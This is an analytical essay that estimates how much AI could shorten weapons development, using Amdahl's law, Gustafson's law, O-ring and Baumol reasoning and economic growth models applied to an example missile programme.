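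AI may save more time in simulation. To predict how air flows around a missile, engineers divide the space around it into millions of small cells and solve equations of motion for each. An AI model trained on the results of earlier simulations can instead estimate the flow around a new shape in seconds. Developments Today's *The Computational Bottleneck in Hypersonic Development* says that detailed simulations of scramjets, engines for flight above five times the speed of sound, could take years of computing time, and that Chinese scientists have reportedly developed AI software to speed them up.

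Such a model works best on shapes similar to the ones it learned from. For an unusual design, engineers would have to run the slow simulation again or make measurements, so the largest speed-ups would come where they already know most. Faster simulation might also lead them to try a thousand shapes instead of ten, which could produce a better missile without getting it fielded any earlier. How far simulation can replace flight tests depends on how well the model matches reality, not on how fast it runs.

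### Paperwork

Weapons programmes also produce requirements documents, cost estimates, contracts, test plans and safety cases. Experiments in ordinary offices suggest AI can help with this work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a trial that found large time savings in professional writing, especially for less skilled writers, and research that found customer-support staff were 14 to 15 per cent more productive with AI. Both concern short tasks. A contract officer may spend an afternoon writing a document and then wait weeks for a lawyer, a budget office and a supplier to reply.

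Getting a program authorised for a military network involves both writing an application and waiting for officials to certify that the program is safe to use there. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that this routinely takes three to six months or longer, although the Pentagon now wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. Approval on the Army's office network does not automatically carry over to equipment in the field, so the same program may need another assessment. AI could write the applications faster, but offices would probably save more time by accepting each other's assessments.

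The example programme spends 24 months on approval and funding. If staff spent four of those months writing, an AI that wrote everything instantly would still leave 20 months. An AI that also answered reviewers' questions and found mistakes before submission might save more, by avoiding a second round of review.

### A range for the design stage

No single figure for the design stage would be credible, so it makes more sense to try several:

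| Assumption | Speed-up | Design time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Design gains as much as software releases did | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| Drafting ten times faster, human review unchanged | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Instant drafting, human review unchanged | 5 | 7.2 |
| Automatic checks also replace half the review | 10 | 3.6 |

The first row is a cautious guess for the tools of early 2026, and it assumes that 30 per cent more releases would mean each release arrives proportionately sooner. The last two rows fit the kind of AI that Aschenbrenner and Lavelle have in mind. The mathematical projects make a tenfold speed-up believable for work that a computer can fully check, but the same speed-up in missile design would require much better automatic checks than engineers have now.

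The choice of estimate matters less at higher speed-ups. Going from a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.6 saves almost 18 months, while going from 5 to 10 saves fewer than four. Forecasters who disagree about whether AI will speed up design fivefold or tenfold can therefore still expect nearly the same fielding date.

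## Calculating the limit with Amdahl's law

If AI made design ten times faster, the example programme would take 111.6 months instead of 144, an overall speed-up of only 1.29. Amdahl's law, the general formula for this calculation, comes from a 1960s argument about how to build faster computers.

### Amdahl's argument about computers

In a short conference paper, Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, disputed some engineers' belief that single processors had almost reached their limit and that progress would have to come from connecting many of them. About 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed in ordinary use were housekeeping, which meant managing data rather than calculating with it. That share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to consist of steps that had to follow one another, so extra processors could not share the work.

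Amdahl accepted that a machine built for a single purpose might need only half as much housekeeping, but thought it highly improbable that it would need only a third as much. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, of which 40 are housekeeping. If designers halve the housekeeping and extra processors finish everything else instantly, the job takes 20 minutes, which is five times faster. If they cut the housekeeping to a third, it takes about 13 minutes, which is 7.5 times faster. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times. He concluded that engineers would waste their effort on parallel processing unless they also made sequential processing faster by nearly as much.

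Amdahl's paper has no equations, and other people wrote the formula now named after him to express his argument. The paper is also less pessimistic than the law's reputation suggests. Amdahl noted that engineers had repeatedly overcome obstacles in sequential computers, even though it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next one. The same could be true of fielding weapons, so an analyst has to ask whether testing, production and approval can get faster, rather than assume that they cannot.

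### The formula

Take the old total time as 1. Let p be the share of that time that AI speeds up, and s the speed-up. The rest of the work still takes 1 − p. The work that AI affects used to take p and now takes p/s. The new total is the sum of the two, and the overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero. The overall speed-up therefore approaches 1 / (1 − p) but never exceeds it, however good the AI becomes.

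Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the formula to chip design, where AI agents can write circuit descriptions very quickly. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, reports speed-ups of up to 50 times for part of this work. But if writing took up a hypothetical 20 per cent of a project and AI did it 20 times faster, the whole project would go only 1.235 times faster. Even instant writing would raise that only to 1.25.

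AI will usually speed up several stages by different amounts. The formula then has one term for each stage:

overall speed-up = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + … + pₙ/sₙ)

The shares p₁ to pₙ add up to 1, and a stage that AI does not affect has a speed-up of 1. In practice it is easier to work in months, dividing each stage's length by its speed-up, adding the results, and comparing the new total with the old one.

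Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, did this for an imaginary three-year research project with very advanced AI:

| Kind of work | Months before | Speed-up | Months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, analysis and writing | 24 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Laboratory work that can go faster | 9 | 25 | 0.36 |
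| Waiting for biological processes | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 10 | 3.6 |

Waiting for cells or animals to grow takes three months, which is 8 per cent of the project before AI speeds up the other work and 83 per cent afterwards. Further improvements to the AI could save at most 0.6 months.

The tenfold result depends heavily on speeding up the laboratory work. If AI sped up only the thinking, analysis and writing, the project would take 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. Hebenstreit and colleagues took their speed-ups from the high end of published results, mostly for single tasks, and seven of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. Weapons programmes also have less scope for such gains, because design takes up only a quarter of the example programme, whereas two-thirds of this project is work done with information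 alone.

### The example programme

Design takes 36 of the 144 months, so p is 0.25. If AI makes design ten times faster, it takes 3.6 months, and the other stages still take 108. The total is 111.6 months, a speed-up of 1.29. If AI reduces the missile's design time to zero, the total is still 108 months, or nine years, which is a speed-up of 1.33.

Averaging the speed-ups is an easy mistake to make. If a quarter of the programme goes ten times faster and three-quarters goes at the old speed, the average is 3.25. But a programme 3.25 times faster would finish in 44 months, and the stages that AI does not speed up take 108 months on their own.

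The time to the first missile depends on all the stages together, not just the slowest one. In the example programme, removing design, the longest stage, leaves stages of at most 30 months each, but they still add up to 108 months. People often describe Amdahl's law as a rule about the slowest part of a system, as Fortune (2026) did when it reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had invoked the law to describe AI's effect on jobs. That description suits the output rate of a production line, which cannot turn out missiles faster than its slowest station can handle them.

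Since nobody knows design's true share, it is worth trying others. The next table keeps the total at 144 months, gives design 15, 25 or 50 per cent of it, and uses some of the design speed-ups estimated earlier:

| Speed-up of design | Overall, if design is 15% | Overall, if design is 25% | Overall, if design is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 3.6 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.82 |
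| No time at all | 1.18 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Instant design still leaves 122.4 months if design's share of the time is 15 per cent, and 72 months if it is 50 per cent. Once AI makes design several times faster, the share matters more than the exact speed-up. At a share of 25 per cent, moving from design that is 3.6 times faster to instant design raises the overall speed-up from 1.22 to 1.33. Doubling the share to 50 per cent, with design still instant, raises it from 1.33 to 2. More data on how programmes spend their time would therefore improve the forecast more than another benchmark of AI's engineering skill.

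The share should include all the desk work that AI speeds up, including work outside the design stage. If AI did both the design and the four months of approval paperwork instantly, the total would fall to 104 months and the overall speed-up would rise to 1.38. Engineers also analyse data and write reports during testing, but they often do this while other tests are running, so this work may not be on the critical path.

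An analyst can also start from a target and calculate the speed-ups it would require. Aschenbrenner's scenario of a century of military advances in under a decade implies a pace at least ten times the old one. At ten times the pace, the example programme would take 14.4 months. Even if design were instant, the other stages would have to shrink from 108 months to 14.4, which is 7.5 times faster on average. They would have to go 8.5 times faster if design's share were 15 per cent, and five times faster if it were 50 per cent.

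If one stage doesn't get faster, the others must speed up by more than 7.5 times on average to reach an overall speedup of 7.5. For example, if soldiers still needed six months of training, the other four stages would have to take a total of 8.4 months instead of 102, about 12 times faster.

A less ambitious target is much easier to reach. Many people would call a cut from twelve years to three dramatic. If design were instant, the other stages would need to go three times faster on average. Speeding up testing, production and approval that much would be hard, but wartime governments and new factories might plausibly achieve part of it.

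### When the formula holds

Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so people can dispute only whether it applies to a given case. It applies to a weapons programme if the job is fixed, the stages run in sequence, and changing the length of one stage does not change the length of another.

A fixed job means that the programme has to do the same work before and after AI arrives. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between sequential and parallel work among the assumptions that no longer hold for modern computers. In a weapons programme, a government could drop a review or accept fewer tests. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* says that published estimates of how much office work has to stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, and that none measures the minimum the work requires. Likewise, the 24 months for approval and funding in the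 example are how long officials take, which may be far longer than they need.

The assumption that stages run in sequence often fails as well. Wang points out that chip designers can overlap writing and checking, which shortens a project even when the total work stays the same. Overlap can also give a stage slack, so that speeding it up saves no time.

Amdahl gave an example of parts that affect one another. Two processors that share a memory sometimes need the same section of it at the same time, so one has to wait. He estimated that such a pair would do only 1.8 times the work of one processor, while needing 2.2 times the hardware.

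In weapons development, the quality of the design affects how long testing takes. Suppose AI makes design ten times faster but the designs contain more faults, so testing and fixes take 45 months instead of 30. The total rises to 126.6 months, and the overall speed-up falls from 1.29 to 1.14. If the AI instead prevents enough faults to halve testing to 15 months, the total is 96.6 months and the speed-up is 1.49. That is more than the 1.33 from instant design alone, so 1.33 is not a firm limit. The effect on testing matters because most of the delayed programmes studied by the Pentagon's test office had performance problems that were found in testing.

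A change to a design can also force engineers to repeat tests they have already done. Wang describes an invented chip project in which writing takes 20 units of time, coordination and review take 10, and checks take 70. Making the writing 20 times faster cuts the total from 100 units to 81. If three-quarters of the old checks also stay valid after a change, and keeping track of them takes four units, the total falls to 32.5. A missile programme could save time in the same way if engineers could show that a change to the homing sensor did not require new tests of the motor.

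Each assumption has its own check in a later step of the estimate:

| Assumption | How it could fail | Step that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The job is fixed | A government drops a review | Asking which stages people can merge or remove |
| The stages run in sequence | A factory installs tooling before tests finish | Asking which stages can overlap |
| Stage times do not affect one another | A faulty design lengthens testing | Correcting for dependence between stages, for which economists have a more general formula |

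The formula allows the slow stages to speed up too. The calculations above mostly used a speed-up of 1 for them, but an analyst who has studied testing, production and approval separately can use a better figure for each.

### Using AI for a bigger job

Engineers may also respond to faster tools by attempting more. Gustafson (1988) made this objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, based on experience with a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories. He and his colleagues ran three programs, on stress in beams, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. The sequential part took only 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of the time, which by Amdahl's formula would limit the speed-up to between about 110 and 200. They reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021.

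They had not broken the formula. They had given the larger machine larger problems. A physicist with a faster computer usually runs a more detailed simulation in the same time, instead of finishing the old simulation sooner. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long one processor would need for the larger job. If s′ is the share of time that the parallel machine spends on sequential work, p′ is the share it spends on parallel work, and N is the number of processors, then:

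scaled speed-up = s′ + p′ × N

Suppose a job takes ten hours on one processor, and one of those hours is sequential work. With 100 processors, the same job takes 1.09 hours, so it runs about nine times faster. Now suppose the physicist makes the job bigger until it fills ten hours on the new machine, again with one sequential hour. A single processor would need 901 hours for this larger job, so the scaled speed-up is about 90. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the sequential hour is a tenth of the small job but only about a thousandth of the large one.

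The military counterpart would be a design team that keeps its 36 months and uses AI to do ten times as much design work. It could compare many more shapes, simulate more kinds of attack and perhaps produce a better missile. Gustafson's formula gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 10, or 3.25, so in 144 months the programme would do work that used to take 468. Averaging the speed-ups therefore correctly measures how much more work fits into the same time. It gives the wrong answer for how soon the missile arrives, because an army under attack from cheap drones this year would still wait twelve years for it.

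More design work doesn't necessarily produce a much better weapon, since engineers might find most of the improvement in the first fifty shapes and very little in the next thousand. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's reasoning to AI-assisted work, suggests another limit. In its model, AI agents handle routine subtasks and people handle whatever is new, so extra agents help with more routine problems but not with more novel ones. If this model is right, AI would produce variants of known missiles more easily than new kinds of weapon. The paper's simulations work out the model's consequences but do not test it against real projects.

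Gustafson's argument also assumes that the sequential work does not grow with the size of the problem. This was true of sequential work in the Sandia programs, such as loading the program, but it may not be true of weapons. A missile team can meet this condition if it compares a hundred designs on a computer and builds only the best. If it wants to field ten different missiles, it needs ten sets of prototypes, ten series of tests and probably several production lines. AI could therefore improve the quality of each new weapon more easily than it could increase the number of new weapons.

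In a long rivalry, getting better weapons might matter more than getting them sooner. Aschenbrenner's claim could then be partly right even if fielding times hardly changed, because each new generation of weapons would be a much larger advance on the last. But the technology in those weapons would still be old when units received them, since engineers have to settle on it years in advance.

### The cost of delay when technology moves faster

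Tom Davidson's post on slow procurement calculates this ageing by multiplying the delay by the pace of progress. Its 90-year lag comes from three years of procurement at 30 times the old pace. The lag would still be 30 years with a one-year delay at that pace, or with a three-year delay at the tenfold pace that Pruet and colleagues consider.

Three years is short compared with the example programme. If engineers choose the missile's technology when design begins, units receive it ten years later. Making design ten times faster cuts that to 7.3 years. If research moved at 30 times its old pace, the missile would arrive 219 years behind the latest technology, measured in progress at the old pace, instead of 300. Figures this large are hard to take literally, but they show that faster design would not keep weapons up to date if research accelerated much more than fielding did.

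Davidson's point depends on the same premise as the bottleneck argument. If testing, production and approval could speed up along with research, the 90-year lag would not arise. The bottleneck argument is about how long the army waits, and Davidson adds how much technology changes in that time. A slow stage that did little harm when weapons stayed modern for decades does great harm when they go out of date in months.

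The 90-year gap is between a force's equipment and the latest technology, not between the force and its enemy. Suppose two rivals have access to the same science, which advances at 30 times the old pace. If both take three years to field a weapon, both have equipment that is 90 years of old-pace progress behind the science, and neither has a technological lead. If one takes two years instead, it leads by 30 years of old-pace progress. The technological balance between them depends on the difference between their delays, multiplied by the pace.

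Small differences in fielding time could therefore matter a great deal. If technology advanced at 30 times the old pace, a country could match the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in the Gulf War by fielding its weapons 8 to 12 months sooner than its rival. Faster progress would add weight to Horowitz's worry that China might adopt AI faster than the United States. For its lead to matter, a country would also have to field the newer weapons in quantity.

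A thirtyfold pace is a strong assumption, because research has bottlenecks too. By Amdahl's law, a fixed research project can go 30 times faster only if the work that isn't sped up took less than 3.3 per cent of the original time. In the biomedical project that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe, waiting for biological processes takes 8.3 per cent, so the speed-up could never exceed twelvefold. Gustafson's argument suggests that research as a whole can exceed this limit by running more projects at once, but that would require more laboratories as well as better AI. Progress might reach a thirtyfold pace first in software and mathematics, in which case armed forces that were slow to field new hardware would fall less than 90 years behind in missiles and aircraft.

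Davidson proposes making procurement much faster, probably by automating it, and concedes that many people in AI safety would instinctively prefer to delay military use of AI. Another proposal is to hold back rapid technological progress until procurement is both fast and safe. Governments could also watch more closely for anyone building weapons in secret. Automating procurement would mainly shorten approval and funding, so in the example programme it could save at most 24 months. At 30 times the old pace, technology would advance by 60 years' worth of progress in that time, but the 84 months of work after design would remain.

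## Correcting for dependence between stages: O-ring and Baumol reasoning

Amdahl's law leaves out how the quality of one stage can affect the others, as when a faulty design lengthens testing. Economists have studied this kind of dependence for decades, mostly to explain wages and growth. Two of their ideas, O-ring production and the Baumol effect, help correct the estimate, and a formula from growth economics includes Amdahl's law as a special case.

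### One bad part can ground a missile

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its boosters. Nearly everything else on the shuttle worked. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled products of this kind, where a mistake in any one of several tasks can destroy most of the value of the rest. In the simplest version, the product is worth V if every task succeeds and nothing otherwise. If each task has its own probability of success, q, and failures are independent, then:

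expected value = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a missile works only if all ten of its parts work, and each part works 95 per cent of the time. The missile then works only 60 per cent of the time. If AI helps engineers raise nine of the parts to 99.9 per cent but does nothing for the tenth, a rocket motor, the missile works 94 per cent of the time, and the motor causes most of the remaining failures.

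Improving the motor is worth more now that the other nine parts are good. Raising it to 99.9 per cent would have added 3 percentage points to the original missile's reliability, but now adds almost 5. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, a month saved in testing is worth one month however fast design becomes. Kremer used the same reasoning about reliability to explain why firms match highly skilled workers with one another, since a careless worker does the most damage where everyone else is careful.

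Reliability also affects time. Suppose a full round of tests and fixes takes 18 months, and the army repeats it until the missile passes. With a 60 per cent chance of passing each round, the missile needs 1.67 rounds on average, or 30 months, the length of the testing stage in the example programme. With a 94 per cent chance, it needs 1.06 rounds, or 19 months. If design were also instant, the whole programme would take about 97 months, a speed-up of 1.48 instead of 1.33. This probably overstates the gain, because engineers learn from each failure and rarely have to repeat every test.

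AI can also make testing take longer than it did before. If AI proposed an unfamiliar motor that worked only half the time, the missile would need two rounds on average, and testing would take 36 months, even though nine of its ten parts were almost perfect.

Multiplying probabilities overstates the harm from mistakes that people can find and fix quickly. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory trial in which a robot inserted and soldered motor cables 324 times and failed twice. An operator noticed both faults during routine inspection and repaired each in about 47 seconds. But a missile fault that appears only in flight usually destroys the missile and uses up a test flight. O-ring reasoning therefore applies best to faults that ground checks miss.

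An enemy can also exploit weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can do great harm. Someone using AI against the missile might need only one way to fool its homing sensor, while the designers have to protect every part.

### People move to the work that remains

Automating some tasks can improve the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's model. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better.

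Suppose a test engineer has 40 hours to prepare a flight and divides them equally among four checks. Ten hours on a check gives a 90 per cent chance of getting it right, and twenty hours gives 95 per cent. Working alone, the engineer gets all four right 66 per cent of the time. If AI does two of the checks, also with a 90 per cent chance of getting each right, and the engineer spends twenty hours on each of the others, the figure rises to 73 per cent. Even if the AI had only an 86 per cent chance on each check, the result would still be slightly better than before.

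Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return from automating others, so an employer may do best to automate several at once. An employer may also automate neighbouring steps together so that AI can run them as a chain from end to end, which Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because their remaining tasks become more valuable. Counting the tasks in a job that AI can do therefore overstates how many people it will displace.

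In a weapons programme, this effect would probably reduce the number of failed tests rather than shorten the test schedule. An engineer with twenty free hours can inspect a missile more carefully, but can't make propellant cure faster or get a slot at a fully booked test range. The gain also depends on who has the free time, since software designers whose work AI has taken over may know little about rocket motors.

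### The slow stages take a growing share

In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive. His model divides an economy into activities where productivity rises and activities where it does not. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, always takes its five players a combined two and a half hours of labour. But the players could work in factories instead, so their pay has to rise with factory wages. If factory productivity and all wages double, the labour cost of a car stays the same while that of a concert doubles. If people still want concerts, a growing share of spending goes to them.

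The same thing happens to time in the example programme when design becomes ten times faster:

| Stage | Share of time before | Share of time after |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and funding | 16.7% | 21.5% |
| Design | 25.0% | 3.2% |
| Prototype building | 12.5% | 16.1% |
| Testing and fixes | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Production set-up and first deliveries | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Unit training | 4.2% | 5.4% |

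The stages other than design now take 97 per cent of the total time, up from 75 per cent, although none of them has become longer. Cutting another tenth off design would save about 11 days, while cutting a tenth off the other stages would save almost 11 months.

In the motor factory, for example, the robot raised the output rate of its stage by 81 to 99 per cent. But that stage had taken only about a tenth of the nearly 3,200 seconds needed to make each motor, so the estimated gain for the whole process was about 5 per cent.

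Costs can behave differently from time, because the slow stages can become more expensive as well as take up a larger share of the total. If AI let ten companies a year bring new missiles to the prototype stage instead of two, all ten would compete for test range hours, instruments and skilled welders. Jones makes the general point that bottlenecks earn high returns because they are scarce, and gives ASML's chipmaking machines as an example.

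Suppose a programme costs $1 billion, of which design accounts for $250 million. AI cuts the cost of design to $25 million, but competition raises the cost of everything else by 30 per cent, from $750 million to $975 million. The programme still costs $1 billion. A government that runs its own ranges might hold their prices down, but the companies would then have to queue for them, so the shortage would delay the programme instead of raising its cost.

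High prices also encourage people to build test ranges and train welders, which can eventually ease the bottleneck that raised the prices. Baumol's quintet is an extreme case because the musicians' labour is itself the product. An army, by contrast, wants a missile test for the information it provides, and would accept a quicker test that provided the same information.

### The formula behind weak links

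Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). As Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) summarise their result in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, AI that generated ideas could in principle make growth explode, but the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Their production function combines many tasks into one output. They use a continuous range of tasks, but a sum shows how it works:

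Y = Z × (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task, the α's are their weights, and Z covers other influences on productivity. Machines can completely replace people within a task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, so every task is essential.

When σ is 1/2, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes:

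Y = Z / (α₁/Y₁ + … + αₙ/Yₙ)

With Z equal to 1, the weights as shares of time and the Y's as speed-ups, this is exactly Amdahl's law.

Jones and Tonetti also work out what happens when some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. The exponent on each task is negative when σ is below one, so an infinite task adds zero to the sum and drops out. If those tasks used to account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of:

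(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For a quarter of the work, the result depends heavily on σ:

| σ | That quarter ten times more productive | That quarter infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.59 | 3.16 |

As σ approaches zero, the gain disappears. Production then needs inputs in fixed proportions, so a factory with one motor can make only one missile, however many guidance units it has. As σ approaches one, the gain from infinite productivity grows without limit. At 0.8, it matters a great deal whether AI makes design ten times or a thousand times more productive, whereas under Amdahl's law the difference hardly matters.

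These figures assume that nobody changes jobs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research and lets people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI can do a share a of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, the most that research output can rise is by a factor of:

(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

For a quarter of the tasks, this gives 1.51 at σ = 0.3 and 1.78 at σ = 0.5. As σ approaches zero, it falls to 1.33, which is Amdahl's limit again. Tasks are then needed in fixed proportions, so the only gain comes from reassigning the quarter of staff whom AI has replaced, which gives the other tasks a third more people.

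Amdahl's law therefore appears both when σ is 1/2 and nobody moves, and when σ is close to zero and everybody moves. The version with movement is closer to how a computer works, since a processor that finishes one instruction sooner starts the next one sooner. Similarly, in a weapons programme with sequential stages, the next stage can start early when designers finish early.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

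Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. These should be upper limits for σ, because firms can also switch tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute. A σ below one would also explain why computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously.

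With such a low σ, even extreme automation has modest immediate effects. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Doing the same for cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP would raise it by less than a fifth. The gain from cognitive work would be 50 per cent if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

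To measure how fast machines had taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. Across American private business, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 2 per cent of the tasks that people still did.

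They then simulated two futures in which automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation:

| | AI continues the pattern of private business | AI makes all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
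| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Infinite income means that growth in the model speeds up without limit. It is not a literal forecast, since some assumption would presumably fail first. Jones and Tonetti regard the two futures as extremes and expect something in between.

The slow result is fragile. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of automation "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines in private business would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Their estimate has also changed between versions, and was about 5 points in a February 2026 talk that Balsinde summarises in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The model's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain almost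 nothing about AI agents.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

Other economists accept bottlenecks but find that growth can still be explosive. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better technology also raises output, which pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning unlimited growth in finite time, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

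The disagreement is partly about whether the list of bottlenecks stays fixed. If AI can never do 5 per cent of tasks, even infinite productivity in the other 95 per cent multiplies output by only 3.6 when σ is 0.3. That limit rises as the 5 per cent shrinks. Tadepalli finds that AI research could accelerate indefinitely even if AI never does all of it, provided the share left to people shrinks fast enough and AI systems become more efficient. In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, with σ at about 0.6 in the main case, research accelerates indefinitely 49 per cent of the time.

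It is uncertain whether automation can spread that fast. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn from data. They find that even when automation eventually becomes complete, the last part is slow. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. Their model still produces explosive growth once people invest the proceeds in more capital, so slow automation at the end does not settle the argument.

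AI might take over physical work last. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an example in which AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. But the gap of about 80 years comes from assuming that a physical task takes ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one, and that the supply of computing power grows by about a fifth each year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the gap would be 23 years. The example shows how AI could take over desk work long before testing and production, but it is poor evidence of how long the gap would last.

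An essay, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), raises several objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, ideas improve all tasks together, but companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model does not separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. It also assigns each task to either people or machines, although better tools might make people more productive at the tasks they still do. The essay concedes that suggesting changes to the model is much easier than building one that includes them.

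The objection about directed research seems the most relevant to weapons. Once testing took more time than design, the Pentagon would have more reason to pay for better tests, and AI researchers would have more reason to work on them. The rising prices Baumol described would strengthen that incentive. But the incentive does not guarantee success. The first Columbia-class submarine is still late, even though shipyards have had strong reasons to build submarines faster.

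The assumed σ is also open to dispute. Bazzichi and colleagues, for example, combine research tasks in a way that amounts to a σ of one, so enough AI output could make up for any shortage of human work. Even a good estimate from the past might not apply to an economy where one input becomes a thousand times more abundant, because it mostly reflects moderate changes in the amounts of capital and labour. People might redesign production to use much more of that input, which would raise σ, or run into shortages that nobody had noticed. And σ would stop limiting growth if machines could do every task, so anyone who expects capable general-purpose robots by 2030 can accept Jones and Tonetti's σ and reject their forecast.

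### From an economy to one missile

Jones and Tonetti's model describes how much an economy produces in a year, whereas fielding time measures how long one job takes. By Amdahl's law, instant design cuts the missile programme to 108 months, whatever σ is in the wider economy. Values of 0.3 and 0.8 for σ therefore don't imply that the programme would go 1.13 and 3.16 times faster, respectively.

The elasticity is more useful for asking how many weapons a country could field each year, and how good they would be, if design became almost free while test ranges and factories stayed the same. For the number of weapons, the elasticity seems likely to be low, because a better design cannot replace a missing rocket motor. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's estimate of 0.25 for AI-written code and the human work that follows it also suggests a low value, although it comes from software. The elasticity could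 be higher for quality because, for instance, a clever guidance program might make up for a cheaper sensor.

An economy also has more room to adjust than a single programme. Over a decade, workers can retrain and consumers can switch to other products. The missile still needs its motor test, and the people who used to design its wings may not be able to conduct one. Money is easier to reallocate than people, so the programme could use what it saves on design to hire a second test crew or buy spare prototypes.

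Kremer's reasoning applies to a missile with little change, since a missile can fail because of one part. Baumol's point about shares of time also holds for a single programme, because it is only arithmetic. The rise in prices, however, depends on how many programmes use AI. One programme using it alone would hardly affect the price of range hours, but AI in every programme could raise that price a lot. An analyst who tested AI on one missile and multiplied the savings by a hundred would miss the price increase.

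The feedback between automation and growth happens mostly outside any one programme, but a long programme could benefit from it. Suppose the six-year simulation were right, and the example programme started today with instant design. Approval, prototype building and testing would take 72 months, so the army would reach production just as growth exploded. An economy with abundant robots, including robots that build more robots, might then finish the last 36 months of work very quickly. The missile would still take about six years, unless growth before the explosion had already shortened the earlier stages.

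## Judging how far physical testing can be shortened

The calculations so far have mostly left testing at its old speed. In the example programme, testing and fixes take 30 months, although a missile flight lasts only minutes. Most of that time is spent preparing tests, waiting for a range, working out what went wrong and fixing it. AI would speed up some of these tasks much more than others.

### What testing consists of

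Testing starts with single parts and ends with the whole weapon in soldiers' hands. For the missile, it would look like this:

| Kind of test | What happens | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Component trials | Engineers fire the motor on a stand, and shake and freeze the electronics | Companies |
| Developmental testing | Engineers launch prototypes to check the design | Companies and government |
| Live-fire testing | Testers fire the missile at realistic targets to measure the damage | Government |
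| Operational testing | Ordinary soldiers use the missile under combat conditions | Military test agencies |

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also describes integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan together and share data so that one event can serve both kinds of testing.

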